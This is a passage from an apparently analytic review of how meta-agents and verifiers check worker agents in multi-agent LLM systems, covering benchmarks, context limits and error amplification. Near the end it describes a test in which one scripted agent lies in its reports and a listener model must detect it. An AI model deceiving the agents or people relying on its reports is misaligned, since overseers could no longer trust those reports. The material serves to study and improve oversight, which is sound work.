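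The other framework was AG2, in which agents solve problems through conversation. With GPT-4, adding a section on verification to the prompt raised accuracy on school maths problems from 84.75% to 89.75%. A design with a separate verifier agent scored only 85.5%.

### Does wrong verification cause failure?

A 2026 study used the same taxonomy to compare failed and successful runs by agents that looked for the causes of faults in cloud computing services. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports how often each failure mode occurred, and *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes the 310 traces. Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent found.

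| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Wrong verification in failed runs | Wrong verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 94% | 50% |

For all three models, this failure mode separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly than any other. Repeated steps, for instance, were common in both. But each trace came from a single agent that investigated a fault and judged its own conclusion, so the study doesn't show how well a meta-agent checks other agents' work.

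The comparison also can't show that wrong verification caused the failures. Part of the gap follows from the definition of wrong verification, which is approving an erroneous output. An agent that reaches a wrong diagnosis has usually approved an error, while one that reaches a correct diagnosis has had fewer chances to. Difficult faults could also lead to both bad diagnoses and bad checks.

An agent might also approve a wrong diagnosis because it lacks some of the evidence and the diagnosis fits everything it has seen. Jha and colleagues found that the agents had often never retrieved the data that pointed to the true cause, but rarely ignored such data once they had it. A stricter checker could have rejected the diagnosis, but someone would still have had to find the missing data.

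Successful runs can contain many errors too. Cemri and colleagues labelled traces without using the outcome and often found incorrect verification in successful runs. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 successful group discussions with the outcome hidden and found at least one error in 91.2%. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed discussions, at 35%, but failures to recover from an error occurred in 37% of successful discussions and 94% of failed ones. This suggests that correcting errors matters more than avoiding them, although an uncorrected error is also more likely to be labelled a failure to recover.

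Sebin and colleagues call wrong verification the strongest predictor of failure, but they also list it among the problems that a run can survive. For example, the GPT-OSS agent verified something wrongly in half of its successful runs, so either it corrected the error later or the error didn't matter.

To test whether the checker has a causal effect, researchers would have to change only the checker. Jha and colleagues built a new system in which ordinary code directs the investigation. With it, GPT-5.1 improved from 8.6% to 86.1% on a score that combines recall with precision and counts only causes found in at least two of three runs. But the new system changed how the agent searched, stored its findings and revised its conclusions, so the gain is weak evidence for the effect of verification alone.

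### LLM review and external checks

Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, so a second judge will often make the same mistake as the first. An external check, such as MetaGPT's test runs, avoids relying on a model's verdict, but someone still has to choose what to test.

In *veriMAP*, the system that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner writes the checks together with the plan:

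1. The planner splits the task into sub-tasks and specifies the format of each result.
2. For each sub-task, it writes checks as Python code, as instructions for a language model, or both.
3. A worker carries out the sub-task without seeing the original task.
4. A verifier runs the code and has a language model apply the written instructions. The result must pass every check.
5. If a check fails, the worker gets the explanation or error message and tries again, up to three times by default.
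6. If the worker still fails, the planner reads the record of the attempts and writes a new plan, with a default limit of five iterations.

The planner has read the whole task, so it can include requirements that a worker or a separate reviewer would not know about. In the debt example, it could require the filings worker to return the figure, the table's units and the amount in full dollars. Code could then multiply the figure by the units and compare the result with the dollar amount the worker returned.

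A badly chosen check would not help. The planner might write code to test whether next year's debt and the later debt add up to the total in the filing. If all three entries are in thousands, they still add up even though the worker has misread every one.

One of the paper's maths problems shows what a good check can do. The task is to find a value of x that is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of a:

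(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for *a* gives a fraction with the denominator x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is zero when x is 2 or −2. The worker concluded that neither value could ever be a solution. A generic LLM verifier approved this conclusion because both values do make the denominator zero.

The planner's check instead put each value back into the original equation. With x = 2, the left-hand side is 16 for every a, so 2 is never a solution. With x = −2, it is 0 for every a, so −2 is always a solution. The check rejected −2, and the worker used the error message to give the correct answer, 2.

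Xu and colleagues compared veriMAP with a single agent and two other planning systems. All planners and the single agent used GPT-4.1, and the workers used the smaller GPT-4o mini.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Plan without verifier | Plan with generic LLM verifier | veriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about several documents) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
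| BigCodeBench-Hard (complex programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP scored highest on all five benchmarks, but its advantage over the single agent ranged from 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG to 0.4 on Olympiads. Adding the generic verifier to planning raised scores on four benchmarks and made no difference on BigCodeBench-Hard.

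The paper also reports false-approval rates, which on BigCodeBench-Hard were 71.6% for the generic verifier and 23.0% for veriMAP's. Xu and colleagues don't state the denominator, but 71.6% is exactly the share of tasks that the system with the generic verifier got wrong. If the rates are shares of all tasks, this verifier approved every wrong final answer. The system would then have had no reason to revise its work, which would explain why it did no better than with no verifier. The HumanEval figures don't fit this interpretation, so it remains uncertain.

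On Olympiads, veriMAP's rate of false approvals was 55.4%, and it rejected correct answers in another 1.0% of cases. On the same interpretation, only 42% of the final answers it approved were correct, hardly more than the 41.2% of all its answers that were correct. The checks may still have improved the system by sending earlier mistakes back for repair. But errors that remained in the final answer had usually passed every check, so the user could learn very little from the final approval.

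A verifier that requires an output to pass every check can also reject good work. If each of ten checks has an independent 2% chance of failing a correct output, the full set rejects about 18% of correct outputs. VeriMAP's rate of wrong rejections was 18.6% on HumanEval and 21.6% on BigCodeBench-Hard, while the generic verifier's rate was below 1% on both.

The planner wrote its checks mainly in Python for programming and maths. On MultiHopRAG, it wrote an average of 7.4 checks per task for a language model to run and only 0.25 in Python. veriMAP had its smallest advantage over the generic verifier on this benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6%, lower than the 79.0% scored by the system with the generic verifier. Planning the checks in advance seems to help most when code can run them, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

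Code can also help find errors in a finished trace. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes AgentRx, which turns tool specifications and task rules into executable checks for each step of a run. On 115 failed runs from three sources, including Magentic-One, AgentRx was 23.6% better than prompting a model at locating the first error that the run could not recover from.

Even automatic marking against a known answer is imperfect. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking with manual review of the solutions. Measured accuracy was higher under automatic marking, and the gap remained as the models generated more solutions.

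### Tasks with no external check

A meta-agent sometimes has to accept or reject an answer that no test can confirm at the time, such as a forecast. The outcome comes too late to help with the decision, and one outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was well judged. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that forecast the outcome of a prediction market. The later agents produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

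A diagnosis can also be hard to check because the visible error may not be the cause. Jha and colleagues give the example of a database that runs out of memory because a flash sale has sent too much traffic through the system. Operators who mistake the memory error for the cause might restart the database, but it will soon fill up again. Confirming a diagnosis may require changing a live service, which could make the problem worse. Sebin and colleagues recommend that an agent show evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it finishes. The agents in the study worked from recorded data, so they couldn't repair the service and see whether the alert cleared.

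Many written answers, such as legal advice, business strategy, and summaries that must select the most important points, also have no complete external check. Code can still check parts of them. In the debt example, it can confirm that a quoted figure appears in the filing and that the subtraction is correct, but it can't determine whether the banks will lend the company more money. The credit analyst might see several successful checks and wrongly assume that they cover the whole answer.

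### When judging is easier than producing

Without an external check, the meta-agent has to rely on a language model's judgement. This can still work well if judging an answer is easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the result is easy.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational advantage from a factual one, where a model may recognise a name in a list even if it can't recall it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that a model checking a long chain of reasoning only has to decide whether each step follows from the last, without having to discover the whole chain as the solver does.

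A valid chain of reasoning can still start from a false premise. Suppose a worker reports the wrong debt figure, $480,000, for a company with $310 million in cash. It follows from those numbers that the company can repay its debt. The debt figure is easy to check against the filing, but a checker that sees only the worker's report has to guess whether the amount is plausible.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how well 15 language models judge answers to 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model acted as both worker and checker, and the checkers did not see the correct answers.

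Checkers approved a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but how well they rejected wrong answers was not clearly related to difficulty. In the approval formula, harder problems tend to lower both p and s, so a meta-agent that checks difficult work may also reject many correct answers.

Checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, but this depended on the difficulty of the problem. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with problem-solving ability. On easy problems, stronger checkers had little or no advantage. On hard problems, the relation was uneven, and in some cases neither a strong nor a weak checker helped much. Using a larger model as a checker is therefore not always worth the extra cost.

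Checkers also caught fewer of the errors that stronger workers made. Iyengar found the same pattern in three sets of programming problems, where wrong programs by stronger models were more likely to pass the tests. The problem can therefore affect external checks, such as tests, as well as LLM judges.

Suppose a developer replaces the worker in the first calculation with a stronger model, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. If the checker still approves 95% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, 95% of approved outputs will be correct. But if the new model's errors are more convincing and the false acceptance rate rises to 60%, the share is only 90%, compared with 88% for the original worker. The developer therefore has to measure the false acceptance rate again with the new worker.

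## The limits of a single context window

Whether a meta-agent catches an error depends partly on what it reads. It usually reads only the workers' reports, because their traces would fill far more of its context window and take more compute to process.

### The token budget

Suppose a meta-agent directs ten workers, and each produces a 40,000-token trace and a 1,000-token report. If the meta-agent reads only the reports, it reads 10,000 tokens instead of the 400,000 in the traces, or one-fortieth as much text.

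A window of 200,000 tokens would hold only five of the ten traces. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, enough for all ten. Larger systems would still exceed it. Kimi K2.6 can direct 300 subagents, which would produce 12 million tokens of traces at this rate, and their reports alone would take up 300,000 tokens.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, reading the ten traces once costs $3.20, compared with 8 cents for the reports. Each further call processes the same text again, so 20 calls would cost $64. But Artificial Analysis lists a 98% discount for cached input, which is text the provider has stored from an earlier call, and this would reduce the cost of 20 calls to about $4.40. A user might well pay this much for an important question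 if reading the traces made the answer more reliable.

The worker decides what goes into its report, so the report will omit any detail the worker overlooks, such as the words "in thousands" in the debt example.

### Reading everything

A meta-agent that reads every trace has more of the evidence in its window, but it may overlook the part it needs. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that older models made poor use of information in the middle of a long input.

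Newer models find individual facts more reliably. In one test, a model must tell apart eight related items hidden in a long text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. On inputs of up to one million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. Such a model could probably find the words "in thousands" among ten traces if asked to look for them, but a checker usually doesn't know in advance which detail is wrong.

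Long inputs hurt performance more when a task requires several steps. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between points and answers questions about the network. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at one million tokens when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given point. When it had to explore the network over several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million.

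*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on a wider range of tasks. A typical model's average score was 24.3% lower on inputs of up to one million tokens than on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but the drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding information fell from 85.0 to 49.7, while its score for learning from examples in the input stayed at 98.3.

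About half of the longer average comes from inputs of more than 512,000 tokens, so the drop at 400,000 would probably be smaller. *ATLAS* cut the middle out of inputs that were too long for a model's window, so some of the decline reflects missing text. It leaves out open-ended summaries because they are hard to score reliably, so it doesn't measure one of a meta-agent's main jobs.

How well a model handles a long input depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several frontier models did well on easier tasks with 128,000 tokens, but all models' scores dropped sharply as the tasks became harder.

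Longer inputs can also lead models to make up more facts. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented more answers about things that did not appear in the documents, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4% to 12.4%. A meta-agent with this weakness might tell the credit analyst about a credit line that doesn't exist.

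A meta-agent's verdict is often a choice between fixed options, such as accepting a result or asking for a retry, and long inputs can make these choices less accurate too. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares Jev, a model built for such choices, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Jev was 93.5% accurate on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% accurate on inputs of around 20,000, although the longer examples may have been harder in other ways. In another test, with inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the input. Ten reports of 1,000 tokens each fall within this range, so even a meta-agent that reads only reports could give too little weight to the fifth or sixth.

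A meta-agent that reads everything may also confuse one worker's material with another's. Suppose the news worker's trace contains an article about a different company with a $480,000 loan. The meta-agent might take the article as confirming the filings worker's wrong figure.

### Reading only summaries

Short reports make these mistakes less likely, but they can leave out the evidence that would reveal an error, such as the units of the debt table.

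*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how agents' success changed as tasks grew from 2 to 32 dependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 when agents kept their normal context, and by about 0.50 when the system compressed it. At these rates, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time with 2 steps would succeed 61% of the time with 32 steps if it kept its normal context, and 36% of the time if the context was compressed.

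Adding irrelevant text also lowered success, but it didn't make success fall faster as the number of steps grew. In these tests, the number of dependent steps mattered more than the length of the context, and shortening the context made long tasks harder.

OpenAI describes a similar loss of information in its coding tool Codex. When the context window fills up, Codex summarises the earlier work, and the summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can instead keep notes and leave the earlier context windows searchable, so the model can look up a test result that its notes omit.

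A meta-agent could use workers' traces in the same way. If each worker cited the source page for the main figure in its report, the meta-agent could open one page of 2,000 tokens per worker. It would read 30,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the full record, and see the words "in thousands". It could still miss evidence that the workers left out of their reports. For example, the filings worker opened a page about the unused credit line but didn't cite it.

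### Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping

A meta-agent can also read each worker's material separately. Patel (2026), in *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping*, describes an orchestrator that does this whenever a worker asks for guidance:

1. The orchestrator normally keeps only a registry, with an entry of at most 200 tokens per worker. Each entry gives the worker's name, task, status, urgency and latest output in brief.
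2. A worker that needs a decision sends a request.
3. The orchestrator enters focus mode. Its context now contains that worker's full context and the registry entries of all the others.
4. After answering, it returns to the registry.

A more urgent request from another worker can interrupt a focus session, but a message from the user has to wait until the orchestrator returns to the registry.

With N workers, the size of the context in focus mode is:

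|F| + (N − 1) × |r|

|F| is the size of one worker's full context, and |r| is the size of a registry entry. Without focus mode, the orchestrator would have to read N × |F| tokens.

If |F| were a whole trace of 40,000 tokens, a system with ten workers would need 41,800 tokens in focus mode instead of 400,000. Focusing on all ten workers in turn would take 418,000 tokens, so focus mode keeps each reading short but doesn't always reduce the total. In Patel's system, a worker's full context is much smaller than its trace and contains the task, earlier exchanges with the orchestrator and a summary of the current output. The system would have to add the source page to catch the misread debt table.

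Patel first tested the method with scripted workers, which asked fixed questions at fixed points. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one expected keyword.

| Workers | Accuracy, focus mode | Accuracy, all contexts together | Tokens, focus mode | Tokens, all contexts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.7% | 60.0% | 561 | 1,191 |
| 5 | 96.7% | 38.7% | 633 | 1,720 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 21.0% | 816 | 2,883 |

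With three workers and all their contexts together, 56.7% of the answers contained keywords from another worker's question, compared with 3.3% in focus mode.

The advantage was smaller when real agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote their own questions. With three workers, accuracy was 79.8% in focus mode and 62.6% without it. With five, it was 83.7% and 63.3%. A language model judged these answers, and a second model found gains of similar size.

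Contexts in these tests averaged at most about 6,600 tokens, so the results show the effect of mixing workers' material, not of very long inputs. The low scores without focus mode are surprising for such short texts. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents on longer tasks, most models were more than 70% accurate with 8,000-token descriptions of their environment. The way Patel's system presented the combined contexts may have made the questions unusually hard to answer.

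Each question in Patel's tests also concerned only one worker, even when the workers' tasks depended on each other, but a meta-agent that combines results has to compare them. For example, while focusing on the filings worker, it could notice that $480,000 is implausibly small only if the short registry entry for the cash-flow worker included the $310 million.

### Two orchestrators for formal verification

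Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested two orchestrators on 423 verification tasks. The orchestrators differed mainly in how much of the workers' history they kept. Each could use up to 50 LLM calls per task, including the workers' calls, and the proof checker Lean accepted or rejected every proof.

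The first orchestrator starts several workers with different advice and lets each run for up to five turns. Workers that don't finish return a one-paragraph debrief. The orchestrator uses these debriefs and any partial proofs to plan the next round, but new workers don't receive the results of earlier searches. With GPT-5.4, workers in the first round made about 11 searches for each proof they submitted, compared with about 5 for a single agent.

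The second orchestrator runs one worker for up to ten turns and keeps the worker's full transcript, including its searches and the checker's error messages. It can then resume that worker or start a new one. In the final version, new workers can also inherit an earlier transcript.

| System, with up to 50 LLM calls | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with short debriefs | 67.8% | 49.6% |
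| Orchestrator with full transcripts, first version | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| Orchestrator with full transcripts, final version | 88.2% | 54.8% |
| Plain agent | 95.0% | 57.0% |

Keeping the full transcript raised GPT-5.4's score by 14 points, or 59 tasks, but raised the smaller model's score by only one task. Some of GPT-5.4's gain may come from letting one worker continue for ten turns instead of dividing the work among several.

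Yao also let the first orchestrator resume earlier workers, though it still relied on debriefs to direct them. Its scores fell slightly, to 66.4% with GPT-5.4 and 47.0% with GPT-5.4-mini, so saving the workers' context didn't help by itself. In small tests, Yao had a skeptical second model review the debriefs, but this made no clear difference. Such a reviewer has only the debriefs as evidence of what the workers tried.

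The plain agent did best overall because it could work on one approach without interruption. GPT-5.4 solved 35.5% of the 62 hardest tasks within 20 calls with the final orchestrator and 32.3% as a plain agent. Within 50 calls, it solved 72.6% with the orchestrator and 87.1% as a plain agent. Yao suggests that an orchestrator helps when the first approach is wrong, but that its decisions can interrupt work that would have succeeded.

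The experiment shows how context affects the direction of work. Because Lean checked every proof, the experiment doesn't measure how often a meta-agent with more context would approve a wrong result.

### Auditing and compressing in the same step

*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an orchestrator with two modes. In Plan mode, it reads a shared task board and assigns sub-tasks. In Reflexion mode, it compares a worker's response with its instructions and looks for unsupported claims. It then marks the sub-task as completed, failed, or in need of a retry or refinement. In the same step, it condenses a successful response into a short summary for the task board. The instructions for this mode include the warning "The Planner only sees your summary".

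In one of their examples, the task is to find Europe's share of a company's wholesale distribution. A worker returns figures for several regions and two years. The summary keeps only Europe's figure, 4,928, and the total, 12,226, which give a share of 40.31%. Plan mode can repeat the division, but it can't check from the summary whether the total includes every region or whether both numbers come from the right year.

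Zhu and colleagues first examined failures in four multi-agent systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. Human annotators attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator and 32.3% to the workers. These causes are sometimes hard to separate, because an orchestrator can fail while trying to recover from a worker's error.

For the main experiment, they gave 679 tasks to orchestrators running on different models, each with seven workers. They measured how uncertain an orchestrator was about which worker to call next:

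H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of choosing worker i. H is 0 when the choice is certain and about 2.8 when all seven workers are equally likely. The researchers then fitted this curve to the change in H over time:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term describes uncertainty that rises and falls as the orchestrator explores the task and settles on an approach. The second grows as context accumulates, and β measures how strongly the orchestrator responds to this growth. Of the six models fitted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest β, at 0.87, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 1.37. In a separate comparison, replacing the workers' responses with clean, correct evidence lowered β from 0.47 to 0.16. This suggests that the responses add to the uncertainty through their errors and irrelevant details as well as their length.

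The curve has six adjustable constants, and the main analysis covers only six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it. In a further test with 12 steps, higher uncertainty correlated with lower success (r = −0.73), but harder steps could cause both.

The researchers also found that more reasoning could make an orchestrator perform worse. GPT-5 completed 25.1% of steps correctly at high reasoning effort. At low effort, it completed 30.2% correctly and used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's own reasoning draws its attention away from the workers' responses. But Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models generally lost less accuracy on long inputs than other models, so the effect may be specific to orchestration or to the models tested as orchestrators.

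Zhu and colleagues did not compare their combined audit and summary with a design that separates the two jobs. Combining them is risky because a single mistake can both let an error through and remove the evidence of it. If the filings worker returns the whole debt table and the orchestrator overlooks "in thousands", it may mark the result as correct and write "debt due next year: $480,000" on the task board. Plan mode and anyone else who reads only the board will then not see the table's units.

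Suppose the audit approves 30% of wrong responses, and half of the summaries omit the evidence needed to reveal the error. If these two mistakes are independent, 15% of wrong responses reach Plan mode with that evidence included. If the orchestrator omits the evidence whenever it overlooks the error, no wrong responses reach Plan mode with the evidence included.

Some evidence may survive, because the orchestrator's instructions are to store large pieces of data separately and refer to them in the summary. But in Plan mode, its instructions are to treat such data as true and not to create verification tasks unless there is a clear sign of an error. Magentic-One's Orchestrator, by contrast, reviews the full transcript as well as its ledger before writing the final answer.

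## Whether a central checker reduces errors

A meta-agent may catch some of its workers' errors, but dividing a task can also introduce new errors in the plan, the handoffs and the final answer. To tell whether the arrangement helps overall, researchers have to compare it with a single agent and with workers whose results nobody checks.

### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and Liu made this comparison for the five topologies described earlier. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and topology. All topologies used the same tools and task instructions, and most teams had three workers.

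The table shows the average share of tasks completed. The last column gives the relative change from a single agent to a centralized team, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is shown as 80.8%. The figures without a decimal are calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent workers | Central meta-agent | Change with a meta-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
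| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks such as email and scheduling) | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

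Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%.

The loss on Terminal-Bench is less certain than the large changes on Finance Agent and PlanCraft. Eight models attempted the same 20 tasks, and the centralized teams completed about 11 fewer of the 160 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kim and Liu say they gave all arrangements the same computing budget, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in the paper don't fit this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralized team could take up to 45 worker steps (three workers, three steps each, five rounds). The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on financial questions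 could therefore come from extra computation.

### Why financial analysis gained and crafting lost

The traces show why the same arrangement helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving the diorite onto the crafting grid. In a centralized team, one worker researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The lookup took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two workers contributed nothing. The messages between agents also used tokens that a single agent could have used on the task.

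On the Finance Agent benchmark, a single agent searched the news about a merger, then the company's filings, then one source after another, without covering enough of them. A centralized team assigned regulation and news to one worker, the filings to another, and the effects on the business to a third, and the meta-agent combined their findings. The debt question can be divided similarly, because a worker can find the amount of debt without first finding the amount of cash.

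Kim and Liu suggest that the meta-agent had little to organise on Terminal-Bench, where the agents had only two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting the answer.

### How much the checking contributes

Most of the gain on Finance Agent didn't require a central checker. Independent workers raised the success rate by about 20 points, compared with 28 points for centralized teams. Teams that debated without a meta-agent reached 60.9%, about 2 points below the centralized teams. Having several workers search in parallel seems to have helped more than having one agent review their reports.

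The independent teams are also a weak comparison. Their final step joined the workers' outputs without a vote or any check for contradictions, so the combined output could contain three different answers to a question with one right answer. The gap between independent and centralized teams on a benchmark such as BrowseComp-Plus therefore includes the benefit of combining the answers sensibly, which a simple vote might also have provided.

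Kim and Liu also counted different types of error in the traces.

| Type of error | Baseline | Independent workers | Central meta-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Numbers off by more than 5% after rounding or unit mistakes | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out information established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | None | 0% | 1.8% |

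With a meta-agent, omissions fell by 47% to 67%, depending on which end of the baseline range is used. Aggregation may explain part of this reduction, since an answer that combines several reports is likely to leave out less. Numerical errors fell by only 12% to 24%. The filings worker's misreading of "in thousands" is a numerical error, the type that a meta-agent reduced least.

If the meta-agent's judgement were the most important part of the system, a strong model should be more useful as the meta-agent than as a worker. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and Liu found the opposite:

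| Models | Stronger model directs | Stronger model works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The differences are small, but all three favour using the stronger model as a worker. A weak worker may never find the right page, and a meta-agent that reads only the workers' reports can't make up for that, however well it judges them.

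### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study's best-known result is that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central meta-agent limits this to 4.4 times. Kim and Liu define this measure as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the traces. The drop from 17.2 to 4.4 therefore doesn't mean that a central checker prevents about three-quarters of wrong answers.

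The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent workers took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and the error counts include no coordination failures for them.

A separate measure does concern wrong answers:

A = E_team / E_single

Kim and Liu put the ratio of a team's failure rate (E_team) to a single agent's (E_single) at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates are 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% for centralized teams and 37.0% for independent workers. The failure rates are therefore 53.4%, 53.7% and 63.0%, which gives a ratio of 1.01 for centralized teams and 1.18 for independent workers. Those averages appear to leave out SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. With all six benchmarks, the ratios are about 1.03 and 1.14.

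By either calculation, centralized teams failed less often than independent workers but no less often than a single agent.

Kim and Liu also tested whether the trace measure predicts success once a regression accounts for other factors, such as the model's ability and the number of tools. The p-value was 0.658, which means that if there were no real association, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 66% of the time. This is weak evidence either way, because the measure has just one value for each arrangement. Several other factors in the regression, such as the number of messages per turn, also have one value per arrangement, so the regression can hardly separate their effects.

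### The largest possible amplification

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) compares networks of agents with networks of genes that regulate each other in a cell. It includes four theorems about teams of agents, one of them on error amplification. Banu describes the theorems' agreement with published benchmarks as qualitative. Basic probability is enough to show that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates in teams this small.

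Suppose each of n workers makes an error with probability p, nothing checks the results, and one error is enough to make the final answer wrong. The chance that at least one worker errs can't be greater than the sum of their individual chances:

P(wrong answer) ≤ np

A single agent with the same error rate gives a wrong answer with probability p. Dividing by p shows that the team can fail at most n times as often:

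P(wrong answer) / p ≤ n

This limit holds whether or not the workers' errors are independent. If three workers each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, the team is wrong 14.3% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as one agent. Kim and Liu's regression covers teams of at most four agents, for which the limit is 4. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents.

Workers with a smaller budget than the single agent might each make more errors, which would raise this limit. But no team can fail more than 100% of the time, and the single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so the ratio cannexceed 1 / 0.534, or about 1.87, for a team of any size.

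By the same reasoning, if the checker approves a share f of wrong outputs and the system repairs every output it rejects, the chance of a wrong answer is at most npf. To guarantee that the team does no worse than a single agent, f must be at most 1/n, so a checker with three workers has to catch at least two-thirds of their errors. It can catch fewer if the parts are easier than the whole task, as they probably were on Finance Agent, but it must catch more if it also rejects correct work or the plan leaves something out.

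### When one worker gives false reports

An agent's report can be wrong because the agent lied, not only because it made an honest mistake. Anthropic tested how well a single agent copes when one of several agents reporting to it lies. The agent, called the listener, made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It couldn't observe the routes itself, so it relied on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable.

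The researchers compared the listener with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, as a system without a checker might. The other excludes a scout once its reports contradict those of two other scouts. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. A central agent can detect a faulty worker in some cases, but how well depends heavily on the model.

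Detection was possible because the scouts' reports overlapped. In the debt example, only one worker looks up the debt, so no other report contradicts its figure of $480,000. To get this protection, a meta-agent has to assign some of the work more than once.

All the scouts in this test reported to one listener and didn't talk to each other, so the results can't show whether a liar does more damage in a centralized team than in a group whose members question each other directly. A liar in such a group could mislead several agents, but those agents would also have more chances to compare its statements.

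### A swarm with a chief executive

Anthropic also tried putting one agent in charge of a much larger group. It gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

The agents received one of three prompts:

- The baseline prompt told them to form teams and work together.
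- The role prompt told them which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The "CEO hierarchy" prompt named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

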